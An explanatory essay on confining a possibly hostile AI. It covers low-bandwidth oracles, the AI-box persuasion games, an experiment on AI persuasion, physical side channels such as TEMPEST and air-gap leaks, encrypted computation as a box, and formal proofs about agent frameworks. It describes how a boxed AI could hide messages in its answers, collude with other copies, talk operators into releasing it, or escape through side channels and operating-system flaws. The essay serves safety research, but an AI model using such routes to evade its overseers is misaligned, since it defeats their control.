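A complexity limit of this kind helps against very large messages but much less against small ones. A sentence of 100 characters takes only 800 bits, and a complicated design could have room for many.

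### One bit at a time

In a second post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) considered how to get long answers through a channel that carries only one bit per run. He imagined a hostile AI that cares more about avoiding its own destruction than about harming people. The AI hands any proof it finds to a filter, which checks the proof and reports only "yes" or "no". The filter accepts proofs for, say, the first ten minutes and always reports at exactly ten minutes.

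People begin by asking whether the AI can find a proof of length 1, then ask a fresh AI about length 2, and so on. Once they get a "yes", they ask whether any proof of that length begins with 0. If so, they ask about 00, and otherwise about 10, continuing until they have the whole proof. This takes about two questions per bit, although Christiano described a more complicated method that would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. The result should be the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so none of the AIs chooses it.

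The weakness is the refusal bit from the factoring example. The filter can confirm a "yes" by checking the proof, but it can't confirm a "no", because an AI that has found a proof can withhold it. If the AIs withhold proofs at the right points, they can steer the search towards a proof they have chosen that contains a message.

Christiano relied on the threat of destruction to stop the AIs from cooperating. Commenters replied that the AIs might cooperate without any contact, because each could predict what others in the same position would do. Christiano argued that an AI has no reason to stay silent if it would suffer the worst possible fate for doing so. He later added a note to his post that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The channel in this design is one bit wide, but the claim that the AI has no influence over the final proof depends on what the AI wants and how it reasons about other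 AIs. The design therefore needs a guarantee about the AI's internal properties, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Limits on outgoing data

AI companies also restrict outgoing data, mainly to stop anyone from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. These limits work because the weights are so large. A model with 10¹² parameters stored at 8 bits each occupies 8 × 10¹² bits, or 1,000 gigabytes. At 1 megabit per second, copying it would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Smuggling it out at 50 bits per answer would take 160 billion answers.

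In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic listed "egress bandwidth controls" (limits on outgoing traffic) among the protections for its Claude Opus 4 model. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, wrote that they were meant to prevent theft of the complete weights. The limits slow the transfer, which gives the company time to notice it.

A company that sells access to a model can't set a very low limit on outgoing data, because the service consists of sending out answers. *Defending against model weight exfiltration* points out that a limit of 800 gigabytes a day would let 1,000 gigabytes out in a day and a quarter. An intruder who controlled the servers could hide the weights in the answers. With a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, each token could in theory carry more than 17 bits. Text that used all this capacity would be gibberish, so an intruder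 who wanted to avoid notice would have to hide far fewer bits in each token.

A bandwidth limit designed to protect the weights has almost no effect on what a model can say to a person. A 500-word answer is about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, and crosses a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about a fortieth of a second.

### Few bits, large effects

Capacity measures how many different things the AI can say, but not how much depends on which one it says. If a government asks an oracle which of two policies to adopt and follows its answer, the AI has chosen the policy with one bit. The effect of an answer depends on what the person who believes it can do.

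An answer can be harmful even if the AI had no choice over it. Christiano gave the example of a request for a cancer cure where nearly every treatment that meets the stated conditions would also wipe out humanity. Even a perfectly neutral selection would then produce a disaster. Limiting capacity does not correct this, because the fault is in the question.

The number of bits matters more when the AI has to change somebody's mind. A bare "yes" gives a sceptical reader little reason to believe it, whereas in a long conversation the AI can offer reasons and respond to doubts. The two main bodies of evidence on how well this might work are a set of informal games and a large controlled experiment.

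### The AI-box games

When people told Eliezer Yudkowsky that they could keep a dangerous AI safely in a box, he usually replied that a superintelligence would persuade them to let it out. Some answered that no words could make them do it. Yudkowsky offered to test this in a text conversation, with him playing the AI and the other person playing the gatekeeper.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the game's rules. The gatekeeper must take part in the conversation for the full two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily agrees to release the AI, so tricking them into typing the words doesn't count. The AI player can make promises and threats within the story, but real bribes and threats are forbidden.

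In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports that he played five games. He won the first two, where he would have paid the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for keeping him in. People then began to offer him stakes of thousands of dollars, and he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. Both sides had agreed to keep the conversations secret, since he expected readers to say they would have acted differently. He has revealed only that there was no special trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

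These games are weak evidence about how often a real gatekeeper would give in. Five games are too few to estimate a rate, the players chose to take part, and outsiders can't examine what persuaded the losers. A gatekeeper who lets out an imaginary AI loses a little money, while a real gatekeeper might believe that everyone's life was at stake. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a later game that the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found it uninteresting. One commenter thought that a gatekeeper could win by giving the same refusal to every offer. Another pointed out that with a real AI he could think about a request overnight and consult other people, which the game doesn't allow.

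But some of the differences favour the AI. A real AI could talk to its operators for months, could trick them, and might have something valuable to offer, such as a working drug. It might also be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky. The games show that some people who were confident they could not be talked into releasing an AI were wrong, so a designer should not base a guarantee on an operator's confidence.

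### Measuring persuasion

Far more evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, run by researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The software randomly assigned them to a human persuader, an AI told to persuade with information, or, as a control, an AI that discussed something unrelated to politics. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person.

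The human opponents had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers in most groups. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group moved opinion compared with the control conversation and how much further the AI moved it.

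| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The bottom two rows are not directly comparable, because the last lead comes from a single experiment and the others from pooled results. Within its own experiment, the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote more and used more facts, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI,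 compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

In a further test, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's output channel by holding it to roughly the debaters' message length and reply speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

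This result supports restricting the length and speed of answers, but the slowed AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater and shifted opinion by nearly 10 points. Fifty words per message is far more than the few bits that designers of low-bandwidth oracles have in mind, and the experiment did not test anything that narrow.

The total number of claims a group or an AI made was a better predictor of how persuasive it was than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when their partner's claims were false. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

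In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So the AI's advantage extended to a real decision, although participants had at most £1 at stake.

Most of the effect on opinion faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on participants who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation decision. This is only partly reassuring for boxing an AI, since an operator needs to stay persuaded only long enough to act. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and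 an operator might talk to the AI every day.

Changing a stranger's view of a policy is also much easier than getting a trained guard to break a rule. The participants had nothing at stake and no reason to distrust their partner, whereas operators would know that the AI might want to manipulate them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade its operators to release it. It is better evidence about the less dramatic danger that an operator will take an AI's advice because the arguments for it seem good.

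A discussion under *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* shows why a permitted answer may be enough to cause harm. One commenter suggested asking the AI for a textbook on how to build a safe AI, so that researchers could do the work themselves and understand every step. Another doubted that words and diagrams on a page could quickly take over anyone's mind. A third replied that they wouldn't have to, because one well-disguised error in the textbook could lead its readers to build an unsafe AI.

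### Formal answers to narrow questions

Supporters of restricted oracles can reply that all this evidence concerns free conversation. The AI in the persuasion experiment succeeded by presenting many claims, and Yudkowsky had two hours to talk. An AI that can print only an answer such as "7 13" can't do either. If a machine checks the answer and its format leaves no room for argument, the answer contains nothing that could persuade a reader.

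davidad wants to apply this principle much more widely. In his view, until researchers know how to give an AI the right values, the most capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people have agreed on in advance. He would not release such a system as a general-purpose chatbot. One of his suggestions is to have weaker AIs examine each action that the system proposes and reject any that they can interpret as a message to people.

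A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* objected that mass manipulation by AI would itself be a catastrophe, and that it is extremely hard to define in a formal specification because somebody would have to say when an argument is leading people away from their real values. davidad answered that his system would accept only one kind of argument from the superintelligence, a proof that a proposed control program meets the specification. People would settle all questions about what is desirable while writing the specification, with help from AIs no smarter than themselves.

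That answer deals with the proof, but the control program must still act in the world, where it might affect what people think. davidad would score a plan lower the further it makes the world depart from what would have happened without powerful AI, while treating human behaviour as largely unpredictable. He expects the best plan would then leave people alone. The commenter replied that any useful action has countless side effects, and that it was unclear how the score would permit those and still rule out propaganda. davidad also accepted that somebody could deliberately add a detailed model of how people respond to language, and that the resulting program might then try to persuade them. He treats this as misuse, which his plan would address separately through near-global limits on computing power, supported by monitoring.

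The Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle is a more extreme design that avoids these difficulties. People choose a theorem in advance and write it in the language of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. The AI sends a proof to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the verifier. Nobody reads the proof, so it can't persuade anyone or pass on a hidden message. If the verifier is sound, a 1 is trustworthy whatever the AI's goals are, although a 0 may only mean that the AI withheld its proof.

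The usual objection is that such an oracle would be safe but of little use for the problems that make people want a superintelligence. It could report that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof, and over time it could greatly speed up mathematics. But AI safety researchers seldom know exactly which theorem they need, because most of their work is finding the right thing to prove. They could let the AI suggest theorems, but it would again have a wide choice of outputs, which it could use to influence how they design the next AI.

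## What leaves the box by routes nobody designed?

A box that restricts an AI's answers does nothing about the heat, sound and radio noise of the computer producing them. In 2022, davidad argued in *Side-channels* that leaks of this kind are very hard to stop. His argument is the strongest reason for thinking that output channels are difficult to guarantee, and it has four steps:

1. Running a program is a physical process, so a difference in what the program computes makes a difference to what the hardware does.
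2. Physical events tend to radiate information in all directions.
3. Anyone outside who wants that information may use any instrument that physics allows.
4. Distance is the best defence, but even distance is imperfect. For example, the moment at which an answer appears is visible as far away as the answer itself.

The obvious objection is to the second step, since a signal may be too faint to matter. Information theory gives a way to estimate how faint. A noisy channel can carry at most

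C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second, where B is the range of frequencies it uses, S is the signal's power at the receiver, and N is the power of the noise. When S is much smaller than N, C is roughly proportional to S. In open space, S falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver 100 times further away gets 1/10,000 of the power. A weak signal that could carry 100 bits per second at 10 metres could still carry 0.01 bits per second at a kilometre, or 864 bits a day. Walls and extra noise reduce this further, but they don't reduce it to zero.

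Distance therefore limits a leak but doesn't rule one out. To prove that no unintended channel exists, an engineer would need a complete model of the hardware, its physical effects, and everything nearby that could respond to them. Ordinary models of computers are far from complete. They treat each row of a memory chip as independent of the others, but on some chips, repeatedly reading two rows can flip bits in the row between them. A commenter on *Side-channels* thought that ruling out such effects might require deriving their absence from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism.

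### Cipher machines

American engineers discovered this problem by accident during the Second World War. The army and navy were enciphering teletype messages with machines that combined each message with a random key from a tape that was never reused. This cipher is provably unbreakable, because the enciphered text reveals nothing about the message to anyone without the key. While testing one of these machines, a researcher at Bell Laboratories noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped. He found he could read the original message from the spikes.

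The story comes from *TEMPEST*, an article in a journal of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, attributes it to Jeffrey Friedman and dates it to 1972. The army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit the spikes outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a building about 80 feet from one of the Corps' cipher centres in New York. They recorded for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 per cent of the text.

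Bell proposed shielding the machines, filtering their wires and masking their signals with others. It built a shielded and filtered version, but the Signal Corps rejected it because the casing trapped heat and made maintenance too difficult. Instead, the Corps told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. That zone extended only 50 feet from its centre, less than the distance at which the engineers had just read the messages.

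The problem was then largely forgotten until 1951, when the CIA read text from the same model of machine a quarter of a mile down its signal line. New rules required signals-intelligence sites to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once, or get a waiver. *TEMPEST* calls the 200-foot figure "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone that officials thought most stations could maintain.

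Bell had found three ways the machines leaked, and investigators kept finding more. A rotor machine's power draw varied with the number of rotors moving, and a microphone could pick up enough of a machine's sound for an eavesdropper to recover text. Some remedies failed or made matters worse. When engineers made all the relays in a teletypewriter operate together, five small spikes became one large spike, but its size still revealed the character. Soundproof tiles made eavesdropping easier because they removed echoes. According to *TEMPEST*, every machine the investigators tested radiated, and they found new leaks faster than they could suppress the old ones.

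The proof about the cipher was correct, but it covered only the mathematical operation on the message and the key. The leak came from the electrical parts that performed the operation. This supports Lampson's doubt that every channel can be listed, since specialists with full access to machines much simpler than a computer failed to do so for years. The cipher machines also leaked by accident, whereas an AI that controlled its own pattern of computation might produce a stronger and more regular signal.

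### Modern computers

Researchers have since measured how much data a computer with no network connection can be made to send. Many of the measurements come from Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The table gives results from three of their demonstrations, AirHopper (2014), BitWhisper (2015) and Fansmitter (2016).

| Demonstration | Medium | Greatest distance | Highest rate |
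|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper | Radio | 7 metres | 480 bits per second |
| BitWhisper | Heat | 40 centimetres | 8 bits per hour |
| Fansmitter | Fan noise | 8 metres | 900 bits per hour |

*A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, quotes 87.5 metres as the longest confirmed range for an unintended channel and mentions suspected channels with ranges of hundreds of metres.

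Copying out the trillion-parameter model from the previous section would take more than 500 years at AirHopper's highest rate. The 50-bit message hidden in a choice of synonyms would take about a tenth of a second by radio and a little over six hours by heat. Physical leakage is therefore a poor way to steal a large model but good enough for sending a short message. In all three demonstrations, though, the researchers controlled the program that sent the signal and had a receiver ready, so the results show how much the channels can carry but not how likely an AI is to find and use one.

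Leaks between programs on the same processor can be much faster. Programs share components such as the cache, a small, fast memory, so one program's activity changes how long another's operations take. The Spectre attack, published in 2018, used this effect to read supposedly protected memory at about 10 kilobytes per second. NetSpectre, a later version that worked over a network, read only 15 bits per hour in its basic form. Manufacturers have patched most of the known flaws, but a commenter on *Side-channels* argued that many unknown ones probably remain, given this track record.

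### The evolved radio

In each of these cases, people set out to find or build a leak, but an automatic search can also find a physical route that nobody had in mind. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, from ten transistors and no capacitors. A computer generated candidate circuits, set them up on a board of programmable switches, measured their output and bred new candidates from the best. The target was 25,000 cycles per second, and ten of the twenty runs came within 1 per cent of it.

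Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had become radio receivers that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby PCs. These signals were steady enough to be scored as oscillation during each two-millisecond measurement.

Other circuits depended on equipment that nobody regarded as part of the experiment. Some worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure them was plugged in. Others stopped oscillating when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The researchers also struggled to explain the successful oscillators. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware failed to oscillate, so their model was missing something the real circuits used.

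Bird and Layzell argue that such a result is practically impossible in simulation, because the experimenter must decide in advance which physical effects to include. Someone proving a theorem about hardware has to make the same decision.

The experiment is weaker evidence about AI systems than it may seem. The radio received a signal rather than sending one. The search could rewire analogue hardware directly, whereas engineers design digital processors so that small electrical variations don't affect the result. The search kept the radios only because the scoring rule rewarded strong output of roughly the right frequency. Training would favour an outward signal only if sending it improved the AI's score. But an AI that understood electronics could work out such a route by reasoning, without any reward for trying it.

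### Limits instead of proofs of absence

Security engineers have mostly given up on eliminating covert channels and instead limit their bandwidth. The US Department of Defense's 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book, classed a covert channel of more than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, since many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered channels of less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel that could exceed 1 bit every 10 seconds.

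These thresholds made sense for protecting large stores of classified documents, but they leave an AI ample room to send a message. At 1 bit per second, a channel carries 86,400 bits a day, or about 10,800 characters. That is 43,200 times the 2 bits a day that davidad suggested for a boxed AI's answers. In the comments on the 2023 LessWrong post *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, its author thought that 2¹⁶ bits, or 8,192 characters, would be "way more than enough" to persuade someone to release a superintelligence. A channel just under the acceptable limit could send that much in a little over 18 hours.

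The Orange Book required developers of highly rated systems to search for covert channels and to measure or estimate the capacity of each one they found. Its limits did not apply to channels that the search missed.

An operating system can close a whole group of timing channels at once by dividing shared hardware in time. It gives each program a fixed slot on the processor, whether or not the program has work to do. At the end of the slot, it clears the caches and other shared components, then waits until a set time to start the next program. Without the wait, if clearing took longer after a busy slot than after a quiet one, the next program could detect the difference. This method leaves hardware idle, because a program that finishes early cannot give its remaining time to another. The operating system must also know about every component that keeps a trace of earlier work and have a way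 to clear it. Even the proofs about seL4, a small operating-system core known for its formal verification, do not cover timing channels.

Engineers still use shielding and distance against leaks that travel through space. The best-known shield is a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, but *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* warns that computers inside one can still leak. Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through the cage much more easily than radio waves do. The post recommends adding signal jammers or putting the machines underground, and mentions an existing data centre beneath 30 metres of granite.

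Together, these measures could make known leaks very slow, which is enough for many purposes. They do not amount to a channel guarantee.

### Encrypted computation as a box

Running the AI in encrypted form is meant to protect against leaks by every route, including those nobody has listed. The hardware's physical behaviour would then reveal nothing usable about what the AI is doing.

A one-time pad, the cipher on the wartime tapes, illustrates the principle on a small scale. Let m₁ and m₂ be secret bits, and let k₁ and k₂ be random key bits. Write ⊕ for addition that keeps only whether the result is odd or even. Then

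(m₁ ⊕ k₁) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k₂) = (m₁ ⊕ m₂) ⊕ (k₁ ⊕ k₂).

A worker who sees only the two encrypted bits can add them without learning anything about m₁ or m₂, and someone with the keys can recover their sum. *Fully homomorphic encryption* allows multiplication as well as addition on encrypted data. Since any computation of limited size can be built from those two operations, a computer can run a whole program without anyone knowing what it is computing. Craig Gentry found the first such scheme in 2009.

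Christiano proposed using homomorphic encryption as a box in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. Someone encrypts the AI's code and data with a public key, and a computer runs the encrypted program. An observer sees random-looking numbers and can tell only how large the program is and how long it runs. If the AI could affect the outside in a way that a feasible computation could detect, an observer could use that effect to tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program. That would break the encryption, so if the encryption is secure, no such effect exists.

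This argument holds for heat, radio and any medium nobody has thought of, because all the machine's emissions depend on the encrypted numbers. It therefore answers the objection that nobody can list every route out of a computer. It replaces the long list of physical assumptions with the assumption that the encryption is secure, plus some conditions on how people use it.

The security of these cryptographic schemes rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe the assumption, but a superintelligence might find a method they have missed.

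The other main difficulty is that the secret key must be kept well away from the AI. The machine's emissions can reveal the encrypted numbers, so anyone who records them and later obtains the key can read what the AI was doing. Christiano also noted that the computer that uses the key gives off radiation, and that a sufficiently powerful AI with good sensors might recover the key from it. He suggested that a quantum computer could probably prevent this leak, so the scheme again depends on physical security at this one point.

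Whoever holds the key also decides what comes out. *FHE can't save us*, a LessWrong post arguing against the idea, warns that this could give a few people a dangerous amount of power. The post considers dividing the key among several parties, such as governments, so that decrypting anything would require a minimum number of them to act together.

### What encryption costs

*FHE can't save us* estimates that homomorphic encryption makes a computation 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower. According to the paper, major advances in algorithms and specialised chips could reduce the slowdown to 10 to 100 times, but AI companies would probably not accept even that.

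Recent work has made language models run considerably faster under encryption, but they are still very slow. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) generated text under encryption with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds. Each token then took 544 seconds, down from 4,715 before they optimised the method. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take more than three days. If the same model takes about 5 milliseconds per token on an H100 without encryption, which is a rough guess, encryption makes it about 100,000 times slower.

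Much of the computation goes into *bootstrapping*. Encrypted numbers contain a little random noise that grows with each operation and would eventually make them unreadable, so the computer must periodically refresh them. By storing earlier results, Kanpak and Unat cut the refreshes per token from 11,751 to 1,072.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes Themis, a system that runs a model with 8 billion parameters on the same kind of processor. Themis passes a 128-token input through all of the model's layers in about six minutes, 4.51 times faster than an earlier system, which took 1,651.9 seconds.

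Both systems do less than Christiano's box would have to. They hide a customer's prompt from the company that runs the model, whereas the box would also have to hide the model, and his proposal involves running the AI long enough to solve a hard problem. Encryption on this scale is far too slow for any leading AI system today, although the improvements within these two projects suggest that current speeds are a poor guide to future ones.

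### Splitting the computation between machines

*A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* proposes secure multi-party computation instead, which divides the program among several computers so that none of them can tell what it is. With three computers, the owner hides each secret number s on a line

f(x) = s + ax,

where a is random. The first computer gets f(1), the second f(2) and the third f(3). Using arithmetic that wraps round at 7, with s = 3 and a = 5, the three shares are 1, 6 and 4. One share reveals nothing, since for any value of s there is a line that passes through that point. Any two shares determine the line, and therefore s. To add two secrets, each computer adds its own shares. To multiply them, the computers must also exchange messages.

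This method doesn't rely on unproved assumptions about hard problems, so it would work even against an observer with unlimited computing power. It is also much faster than homomorphic encryption. In the post's demonstration, a simulation called the Game of Life ran only three times slower than normal, but all three sets of shares were on the same computer, so that figure leaves out the time messages would take to travel between separate sites. The post recommends keeping the computers at least a kilometre apart. A signal takes at least 3.3 microseconds to cover that distance, so a program with a billion multiplications that had to run one after another would wait nearly an hour for signals to arrive.

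The separation matters because anyone who picks up leaks from two of the three computers can reconstruct everything. Using more computers would make this harder, since a scheme can require an eavesdropper to collect shares from more of them. In either case, the mathematics guarantees secrecy only if the sites don't leak to the same listener, which their operators have to ensure with distance and shielding.

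The proposal's history is a reason for caution. In 2023, its author planned to build a box from a quantum encryption scheme that supposedly offered perfect secrecy with little overhead. In the later post, the author reports that the scheme was flawed and that an observer could extract information about the code. Before finding the flaw, the author had already guessed that a superintelligence would have about a 95 per cent chance of escaping even if thousands of cryptographers agreed that the finished box was secure.

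### The decrypted answer

Any output the operators decrypt leaves through an intended channel, and encryption does nothing to limit its effects on readers. A commenter on the 2023 post asked why anyone would run a superintelligence without releasing any output. The author replied that running one is never useful, and that the box was meant to limit the damage if somebody ran one anyway.

Christiano's more ambitious idea was to have the confined AI write the code for a new AI that people could trust. An automatic test would check the code while it was still encrypted, and the operators would decrypt one bit to learn whether it had passed. If it had, they would run the new AI in encrypted form and decrypt only its output. A commenter objected that proving the safety of a program written by a hostile superintelligence would require stronger methods than building a safe AI directly. Christiano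 agreed that the test was the weak point, but he thought checking a proof would be much easier than finding one. The operators could therefore confine an AI without proving anything about it, but they would still need a guarantee of a new AI's internal properties before releasing it.

### Does anyone have to be listening?

A simpler reply to the problem of leakage is that a signal does no harm unless somebody or something outside responds to it. Bell's engineers needed recording equipment 80 feet away, and Guri's experiments needed a receiver ready for the signal. In a guarded building with no phones and no other computers, it is hard to see what a modulated fan could accomplish.

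davidad relies partly on this reply in *A list of core AI safety problems*. He would control access to the hardware strictly enough that nobody is in a position to help the AI get out. If intruders attacked the data centre, the system would erase its contents automatically. Together with limits on the AI's answers and deterministic execution, which keeps outside information from leaking in, he thinks these measures are roughly sufficient. He treats cryptographic boxing as an extra precaution for a civilisation that is willing to wait until it becomes practical.

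The reply is strongest when the AI has little information about its surroundings. It would then have to choose a medium and a code without evidence that anything could receive the signal, and it would get no feedback on whether the signal had worked. A model trained on the public internet is in a much better position, because its training data covers phones, radio and probably the published leakage experiments.

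Keeping receivers away also takes constant work. According to *TEMPEST*, an American officer in Japan found a carefully hidden antenna in 1962 during a routine inspection of the 200-foot zone around his cipher centre. It was under the eaves of a hospital about 100 feet away, and by the next day it had disappeared. An AI's receiver might be much harder to recognise, because it could be something that already belongs in the building, such as a compromised phone or another copy of the AI. Some physical effects don't even need a receiver to interpret them. A flipped bit in a neighbouring program's memory changes what that program does.

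The reply is still a good one for an isolated test site. Guards can search a building for receivers, and a signal that nobody can pick up is a small risk compared with an answer that people read and act on. The reply is much less helpful for a commercial data centre, where the AI shares buildings, power lines and sometimes processors with many other computers, some of which run programs its operators did not write.

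## Can the software around an AI be proved safe whatever the AI does?

Proving anything about heat or radio emissions is hard because nobody has a complete model of the hardware. Proofs about the program that carries out an AI's requests are more feasible, because the program is ordinary code in a language with known rules and can be short. For a language model that acts as an agent, this program is called an *agentic framework*. The model itself only produces text, so when it writes a request to read a file, the framework opens the file and passes the contents back.

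Moon and Varshney therefore want to prove safety properties of the framework instead of the model. They compare this to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which fall into place under gravity when active control fails, whatever the cause.

### An AI that may return anything

A proof about the framework needs some description of the AI, and Moon and Varshney's description assumes almost nothing. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A Dafny programmer can declare a procedure without writing its code, stating only the type of value it returns. The checker must then allow for every value of that type, an approach known as *havoc* semantics. Moon and Varshney model the AI as such a procedure, which returns an action from a fixed list.

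For the factoring system, the list could have two entries, Answer(p, q), where p and q are positive whole numbers, and Refuse. The container follows two rules, much like the earlier checking program:

- If the action is Answer(p, q), with 1 < p ≤ q and p × q = n, print p and q.
- Otherwise, print "no answer".

The policy to prove is that every printed line is either "no answer" or a pair that meets those conditions. The AI could take infinitely many actions, but the proof has only three cases: a refusal, an answer that passes the test, and an answer that fails it. The container obeys the policy in each case, so the proof covers every output the AI could produce.

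Without the condition 1 < p ≤ q, an AI given 91 could also print "13 7", "1 91" or "91 1", and a proof of that looser policy would be just as valid.

### From a model to the code

The two rules above are an abstract model. A real program also has memory, text handling and numbers of limited size, so the engineer must show that the program never does anything the model does not allow. This technique is called *refinement*.

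Moon and Varshney treat both the model and the program as machines that move between states. In state s, an action a produces a *boundary event* e, such as a printed line, and a new state s′. The policy is a statement Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true or false of each step. Let M be the abstract model and I the implementation, each with its own version of the policy. I refines M if there is a way to match up their states and events so that:

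1. Their starting states match.
2. Whenever their states match and I takes a step on some action, M can take a step on the same action, with a matching event and a matching new state.
3. If M's step satisfies its policy Π_M, the matching step of I satisfies Π_I.

Suppose a careless programmer stores the numbers in 8 bits, so arithmetic wraps around at 256. Since 9 × 67 = 603 = 2 × 256 + 91, the program would calculate the product as 91 and print "9 67". It would accept 63 different pairs for n = 91, only one of them correct. Tests that used only correct answers would miss this error. The abstract model uses ordinary arithmetic and would print "no answer" for the wrong pairs, so condition 2 fails and Dafny rejects the proof.

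The soundness theorem has two assumptions:

- *Abstract safety*: M satisfies Π_M at every step, for every sequence of actions.
- *Refinement*: I refines M.

It follows that I satisfies Π_I at every step, whatever the AI does. For any run of I, the starting states match, so condition 2 lets us build a matching run of M one step at a time, using the actions the AI chose. Abstract safety holds for every run of M, including this one, and condition 3 then gives Π_I at every step of the run of I. The argument covers an AI that learns, plans or acts at random, because anything it does is still a sequence of actions.

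The theorem is about a mathematical description of the program. Moon and Varshney can extend it to the deployed system only if every outside effect there corresponds to an event in that description, a condition called effect exclusivity. Their trusted base also includes the policy, the matching of states and events, Dafny's checker and compiler, and the small piece of code that turns the AI's raw text into an action. It does not include the AI, its training or its prompts.

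They claim that the guarantee does not weaken as the AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, but less clear for the assumption of effect exclusivity. A flaw in the operating system can make that assumption false, and a more capable AI is more likely to find and use the flaw.

### The first verified framework

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines of code that runs an agent as a series of connected steps and has four kinds of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace folder, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps.

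AI models wrote most of the mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs, which Dafny then checked. The researchers ran this procedure twice on each of two agents, one that reads files and one that searches documents. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. When the researchers gave the Python code a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

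As far as the researchers know, this is the first such proof about an agentic framework, but the framework is small. They leave larger frameworks, which offer dozens of kinds of action, to future work. The theorem also does not formally cover timing, side channels or several processes running at once.

Even a small policy needs careful reading. In the theorem, the rule about files requires only that a file's path *starts with* the name of the workspace. A path such as /work/../private starts with /work but leads outside the workspace, because the two dots mean "go up one folder". Unless some other code resolves such paths before the check, the agent could read a forbidden file without violating the policy as written.

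### A proof can be valid and empty

An AI wrote the specifications, and the researchers worried that it might merely describe what the code already did, so they had it state the safety property without seeing the code. They also added three automatic tests: the specification had to be valid Dafny, the proof had to fail when they removed most of its content, and it had to fail when another AI inserted a plausible mistake.

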